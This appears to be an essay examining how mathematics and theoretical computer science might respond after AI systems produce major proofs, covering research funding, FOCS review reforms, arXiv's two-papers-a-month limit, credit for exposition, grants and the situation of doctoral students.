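Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral fellow in India, is less sure that the remaining pleasures are enough. In Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026), he describes himself as a recreational mathematician at heart who can enjoy finding an idea even if it is already known. But he feels "an additional happiness" when the idea seems to be missing from the literature. He has used AI substantially in a few of his own papers and can feel the difference. He also fears that brilliant results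 will pile up while fewer people have the motivation, opportunity or ability to understand them.

In *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026) compares AI to doping in sport. Gallagher, who heads the French Mathematical Society, puts much of the blame on mathematicians themselves, who were already making heroes of a few colleagues, awarding ever larger prizes and racing to publish before AI arrived. The comparison fits competition among mathematicians well, but people who urgently needed a theorem would hardly care whether its discoverer had used AI. Her complaint is strongest if much of the value of mathematics lies in doing it.

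*The Branch and the Wish*, an essay by Nisheeth Vishnoi, makes roughly that claim. He argues that mathematicians wished for results and, like King Midas, are finding out that their wish did not include the months spent on a problem one can't yet solve, or "the discipline of remaining in confusion long enough to build an internal map." Institutions measured the results because they did not know how to measure the rest.

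The joy of mathematics is an excellent reason to do it, but a weaker reason for other people to fund it. Bessis points out that people still go to the gym although industrial robots are far stronger, but gym-goers generally pay for their own membership. András Juhász, writing on Proofs and Prompts, says that pure mathematics lies on the border between science and art, and that this has often made it hard to justify to funding agencies. Mathematicians could reply that many results pursued for their beauty later turned out to be useful. If AI can supply such results more cheaply, their usefulness is now a reason to pay for computing time instead of mathematicians.

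Governments pay for orchestras and museums, so they could also support mathematics as part of a country's culture. They would probably favour people who can share it with an audience, such as lecturers and writers, over people who work alone on problems that a model has solved. The discipline of doing mathematics is a better reason for public funding than the joy of it. If long periods of confusion really produce the judgement that Vishnoi describes, they also train the advisers a government needs.

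Someone who loves the subject could still get a great deal from the disproof of ETH. A student might spend a term looking for a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT without reading any of the papers. Unlike everyone who tried before October, the student would know that such an algorithm exists. The student would probably learn a lot without adding anything to what other people know.

### Which reasons justify paying for research?

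The four reasons differ in how well they would withstand better models and in what they give the public a reason to fund.

| Reason | What an expert can add to the ETH disproof | If models did it better | What it gives the public a reason to fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Shorter proofs, new consequences | People would still have to learn, perhaps from models | Students and teachers, and researchers for as long as they explain better than models |
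| Deciding what matters | A choice of questions to pursue after ETH | The choice would still belong to people | A community large enough to have informed tastes |
| Keeping people in charge | Independent advice on encryption | Someone would still have to judge when to trust them | Independent experts and a great many teachers |
| The work itself | Practice and pleasure | Nothing would change | A modest amount, as with the arts |

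Helping people understand proofs is the best reason to employ researchers now, because few people can read the large backlog of AI-written proofs, and some evidence suggests that experts explain them well. This reason is also the most vulnerable to AI progress, because the next model may explain proofs better than experts do. Keeping people in charge is a sounder long-term reason for public funding, because the need grows as machines do more of the work. But it justifies employing fewer researchers than universities do today, unless research turns out to be the only good way to train people who can question a machine.

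Braverman's right to choose and Vishnoi's discipline are stronger arguments when combined with that need than on their own. An adviser who has never struggled with a hard problem may not notice when a model's answer is confused, and a community that no longer cares about any particular question will have few advisers who have struggled with one. If so, society should pay some people to work on mathematics that AI could do faster, much as pilots practise landing by hand. This would be an expensive way to obtain theorems, but it might be a cheap way to develop judgement. Nobody has yet measured how much judgement it produces.

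It would also mean hiring people for different achievements. Calegari compares the October release to printing the classification of finite simple groups on a smudgy duplicator and scattering the pages over the floor. He wants mathematicians to put such pages in order, as Daniel Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon did when they set out to rewrite the original classification. He also wants them to return to the older approaches that the machines bypassed, and he thinks departments should reward this when hiring.

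## How should conferences, publication and training change?

Four weeks before the disproof of ETH, the Stanford computer scientist Omer Reingold told senior colleagues to "snap out of it" in *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning* (2026). He wrote that researchers had stopped denying that AI could do real mathematics and had moved on to anger, bargaining and depression. He sympathises with junior researchers who need time to take this in. But he thinks tenured professors owe them leadership and should keep to themselves any laments about being the last generation of human mathematicians.

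Reingold uses "bargaining" to mean the hope that work can go on much as before if AI companies pause or conferences adjust their rules a little. He supports pressuring the companies and repairing the publication system, but expects the profession to need much larger changes. He also rejects the Fields medallists' idea that open problems were only proxies for understanding. He would love to understand the proofs of some conjectures, regardless of their source.

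Reingold wants universities, funders and conferences to give more weight to communication, understanding and community building when they hire, promote, award grants and select papers. He thinks they should stop accepting badly written papers just because the theorems are valuable, and that they may need to value new definitions, questions and techniques more than ever. He expects these criteria to need changing again, since models may soon explain results better than people and later do better conceptual work.

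Changing thesis criteria as AI changes is realistic, but hard on students. A doctorate often takes five years, so a student who trains as an expositor because committees reward exposition may graduate after committees have stopped rewarding it. A department could reduce this risk by promising to judge each thesis by the criteria in force when the student began, or by newer ones if the student prefers them.

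Reingold also wants researchers to ask what society gets in return for paying them. Clément Canonne, a theorist at the University of Sydney, took up this question on 10 October in *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room* (Canonne, 2026). He argues that senior academics "are supposed to be the adults" and have a duty of care to their students. He wants theorists to work out urgently what their social mandate is, and suggests it could be to create knowledge for its own sake, to spread it, to teach students to think computationally, or to solve problems for society and industry.

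The purpose of theory research would affect which papers a conference should accept. If the purpose is to produce new knowledge, the disproof of ETH belongs at the top of the programme even though no person found it, but if it is to train people, a student's clear account of the disproof may deserve that place more. Theorists are unlikely to agree on one purpose, and a statement vague enough for all of them to sign would not help a committee choose between those two papers.

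Six days after the ETH announcements, Reingold (2026) warned in *A Subversive Message of Hope* that people who treat their field's fate as inevitable give up some of the control they still have. The post offers encouragement but no further reforms. By then, one of the field's main conferences was about to discuss possible reforms.

### What should FOCS accept?

In theoretical computer science, researchers usually publish their best work at conferences, so acceptance at the Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science (FOCS) can make a young researcher's career. People at its business meeting on 9 November, two weeks after the disproof, discussed changes for 2027. Rabani, Canetti and Servedio (2026) then put the questions to the whole field in *FOCS community survey*. Yuval Rabani chairs the committee that will select the 2027 papers, and Ran Canetti and Rocco Servedio lead the steering committee.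 Aaronson advertised the survey on 4 December, when he introduced Braverman's essay. The survey stays open until 4 January 2027, so there are no results yet, and the organisers have said that its results will not be binding.

Conferences have to decide whether reviewers may reject a paper for incomprehensible exposition, "even for an otherwise strong result". OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Dana Moshkovitz could not read without AI help, would probably qualify for rejection. Rejecting it would do the field little harm, because the theorem and its Lean proof are already public, and its place at the conference could go to someone who explains the proof. The rule will become less useful as models write better, because a clear paper will no longer show that its authors understand it.

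Perhaps for this reason, Rabani and colleagues also ask whether each submission should come with a video in which an author describes the results. A video would expose someone who can't pronounce the terms, but an author could read out a script that a model wrote. A live conversation would be a much better test. If FOCS received 500 submissions and two reviewers interviewed each paper's authors for 20 minutes, this would take about 333 hours of reviewers' time. Interviewing authors only for 150 papers that the committee already wanted to accept would take 100 hours.

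Late interviews would also do less damage to double-blind review, in which reviewers and authors don't know each other's names, because reviewers could do most of their work before learning who wrote what. Anonymity protects students and people at little-known universities, and a video would end it at once. The organisers ask whether anonymity should be the top priority, or should give way where necessary to guaranteeing "human agency" and protecting human authors' credit.

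Respondents can also say whether authors should be allowed to use AI without penalty, whether reviewers should be allowed to use commercial models if they understand the paper and take responsibility for their judgements, and whether papers written without AI should be held to a different standard. A lower standard for these papers would be a mistake, because nobody can check that an author used no AI, and the authors most likely to benefit would be those willing to lie.

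The organisers also ask about capping submissions per person, favouring conceptual work over solutions to famous problems, and choosing 15 to 25 papers with wide appeal for talks to the whole conference. Another question is how to cope with several generations of better models within one conference cycle. The 2026 meeting already had this problem, since Peter Jonsson and others were due to present papers that assumed ETH. FOCS could let authors attach a short note listing which of their theorems still hold, which would take little effort and help later readers.

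The survey's one serious flaw is that the organisers warn respondents not to expect anonymity, so a student who disagrees with influential professors may prefer not to answer. Reingold wanted junior researchers to have "a central voice" in these decisions. The survey records whether a respondent is a student, so the organisers could at least report students' answers separately.

### Two papers a month

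Most mathematicians and computer scientists post their papers on arXiv, a free preprint server, before any journal or conference reviews them. Volunteer moderators screen the submissions. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two papers a month, in any subject. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI. Before AI, writing papers took long enough that moderators had to restrain only the few people who submitted unusually many.

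| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026, the first month of the limit | about 42,000 |

The September submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or more than one for every five papers. Submissions in the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years, according to a Chinese news report (闻乐, 2026). Moderators were seeing more thin papers and more "salami papers", whose authors split one study into several papers. A rejected submission counts towards the monthly limit, which gives authors a reason to check their work first. An older rule allows each person only three active submissions at a time.

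The October figure, from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), is 4% above September's. Over the previous two years, submissions had grown by an average of just under 3% a month. One month can't show how many papers there would have been without the limit, but there is no sign yet that the limit has slowed growth.

The blogger telescoper (2026) noticed a likely reason within the first week. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so collaborators can take turns. Five people who write everything together could post ten papers a month. Counting all the authors would prevent this, but would punish students whose supervisors had used up their quota. Two papers a month is also 24 a year, far more than most mathematicians write. If the growth comes mainly from many people writing one or two extra papers, a limit on the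 most prolific can't stop it.

Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle of limiting submissions. She argues that arXiv has let its volunteers' time determine how much science can enter the record, when AI tools now let people get from one result to the next in days. Her objection is fair for a scientist with three good papers in a month. But without any limit, the volunteers would have less time for each paper, and that scientist's papers would wait in the queue behind other people's weak ones.

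The rule also conflicts with AGMAI's advice that AI companies post their results on academic preprint servers. Under it, one OpenAI employee would need just over 30 years to submit all 722 papers from the October release. Separate repositories such as Hexagon, where Anthropic posted its ETH paper, are a better place for collections of that size.

### Rewarding something other than speed

A quota doesn't change the reasons people hurry. *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026) describes them as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Suppose two students each get a proof from an AI system. If both spend a month improving the explanation, readers get two good papers. But the first to publish gets nearly all the credit, so each student does better by rushing, whatever the other does, and both papers end up worse.

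Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell University, wants hiring committees to state in this year's job advertisements which activities they value, and journals and conferences to do the same in their instructions to reviewers. They should not wait for the whole discipline to agree, because the matter is urgent and a consensus can form as they learn from one another. But a student may apply to 50 departments, and if one changes its criteria, the student still has to impress the other 49. A conference such as FOCS has more influence than a single department, because most departments that hire theorists look at who publishes there.

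Daniel Spielman, a computer scientist at Yale University, wants to remove the reward for being first. In *The Big Reset in Mathematics*, Spielman (2026) measures a contribution by what someone did minus what would have happened without them. He compares much current work to a lottery, in which many people ask the same model the same question and one of them happens to get the answer. If ten people each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. Without the tenth person it would be 61%, so whoever wins has added very little, even if nobody else got a proof.

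Spielman admits he does not know how to put this fully into practice. Committees can't observe what would have happened otherwise, so they would have to rely on authors' accounts of their AI use and on clues such as machine-like prose. He would also doubt people who publish in an area they only began studying the week before. That doubt is reasonable for someone who only pressed a button, but a student who has just changed subject because a model solved their old problem could face it too.

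He also suggests that people publish a paper only if they would like to give many lectures on it. Tenured professors can follow this rule without hurting their careers, but a student who needs three papers to get a job can't unless hiring committees stop counting papers.

Spielman used to want companies to put all AI-written solutions in a public repository, but now fears that a badly written public proof removes the incentive to write a good one. An expert might spend months writing a better version, but can't expect much credit and doesn't know how many others are doing the same. He would prefer companies to offer each important solution to interested experts, who would write it up and be its authors.

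After the disproof of ETH, his fear looks exaggerated for famous results, since Ryan O'Donnell and others wrote simpler proofs as soon as the originals were public. The fear is more plausible for an obscure result that only a few people could explain. A company could publish such a proof immediately and keep a public list of who is writing up which result. Nobody would have to wait to see the proof, and experts would know whether anyone else was working on the same one.

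The mathematicians who met at Harvard in October turned several of these ideas into advice for departments. Harvard CMSA's report says that turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics is an important contribution. It recommends that departments explicitly credit this work in hiring and promotion, along with new questions, formalisation and the upkeep of shared projects. Applicants might submit explanatory videos or statements about how they communicate. Departments might also accept research statements without future plans, which makes sense when a model could solve the planned problems before the applicant starts the job.

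A model can draft written expositions and videos, which weakens them as evidence in hiring, as it would at FOCS. But departments already interview their finalists, so they could ask each one to explain an AI-written proof at the blackboard and answer questions, which would test the skill directly.

Patrick Morris, a postdoctoral fellow in Barcelona, wants mathematicians to move away from journal papers towards a wider range of work (*Let's stop writing papers…*, 2026). This could suit exposition, since an interactive website may explain an algorithm better than 20 pages of text. But committees know roughly what a paper in a good journal is worth, and have no similar guide for websites. Until they have one, they may rely more on letters from famous supervisors, which would favour students who already have an advantage.

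### Grants

Spielman calls grant proposals in mathematical fields "often fictional", because applicants say what they hope to do without yet knowing how. AI makes research even harder to plan in advance. A three-year proposal written in September 2026 to find sharper lower bounds under ETH would have lost its premise before most funders could have read it. Funders could let researchers change their problems freely, and judge them at the end by what they and their students learned.

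Harvard CMSA's report calls on universities and funding agencies to put students and early-career mathematicians first. The largest new fund for mathematicians facing AI, a 15-million-dollar programme launched by the Simons Foundation in October, has broader aims. According to Torres, it will pay for workshops on standards for evaluating AI and for access to AI tools. OpenAI and Anthropic are among its funders, so they are helping to pay for standards that will apply to their own products. At 100,000 dollars a year each, the full 15 million would support 30 doctoral students for five years.

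### A student whose problem AI has solved

Doctoral programmes developed around rewarding proofs that were rare and hard to get, as Brune and van Erven (2026) note in *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, a draft plan for Dutch mathematics that draws on Terence Tao's ideas. A student normally has to make an original contribution to knowledge, and for decades a new theorem was the clearest way to do so. In published advice for students and supervisors, which Torres summarises, a group of geometers says that researchers should decide for themselves which questions matter and verify everything a model gives them. This is good advice for a student who is starting out, but it doesn't help one whose question a model has just answered.

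How much such a student has lost depends on what they were working on. Someone who was trying to improve the 1.308^n algorithm for 3-SAT could carry on, because the new algorithms have not been proved faster on any formula that would fit in a computer. Someone who had derived lower bounds from ETH could redo many of them under the weaker hypothesis that Brunner and colleagues proposed. The students who lose the most are those who had nearly finished proving a theorem when a company published a complete proof of it.

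After using AI to solve a significant open problem in queueing theory, Harlev spent three weeks with an adviser reworking the proof until they found what felt like the right idea. Partway through, Harlev began to worry that someone else would publish first. If that had happened, most of the credit would have gone to the other paper, even if its explanation was much worse.

The most useful proposal for such a student is a short one in Harvard CMSA's report, which calls on mathematicians to value the expertise people gain from independent proofs and partial progress, even when AI-generated work overlaps with theirs. This would protect work the student has already done, and a department can apply it to its own theses now if the university's rules allow it. Thesis examiners are well placed to judge this expertise because they can question the student for hours. The student would also need to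 show that their work came first, for example with dated drafts or emails to a supervisor.

A petition warned that AI results may force mathematicians to abandon their projects. In *Only Anatevka*, Ethan Sussman, a postdoctoral researcher at Northwestern University, asks, "Forced by whom?" (Sussman, 2026). No AI company can stop someone from finishing a proof. Mathematicians give up because their own profession rewards only the first proof, and he thinks they are responsible for fixing that. He is right about the cause, but a student with a year of funding left can't reform the profession, so the responsibility falls mainly on people who sit on committees.

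Rewards for explaining AI proofs would help some students a great deal. Students would have to compete with people like O'Donnell to explain a famous result, but a student who has spent three years on an obscure problem may be the best person in the world to explain the answer. Under Spielman's scheme, a company might never find that student, because it would look for established names. The company could ask supervisors in the field who else had been working on the problem.

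The student would still need a job, and FOCS 2027 is most of a year away. arXiv's limit makes no difference to someone with one good paper. A hiring committee reading applications this winter could follow Harlev's advice now by inviting applicants to describe work that an AI result overtook and asking finalists to explain it.
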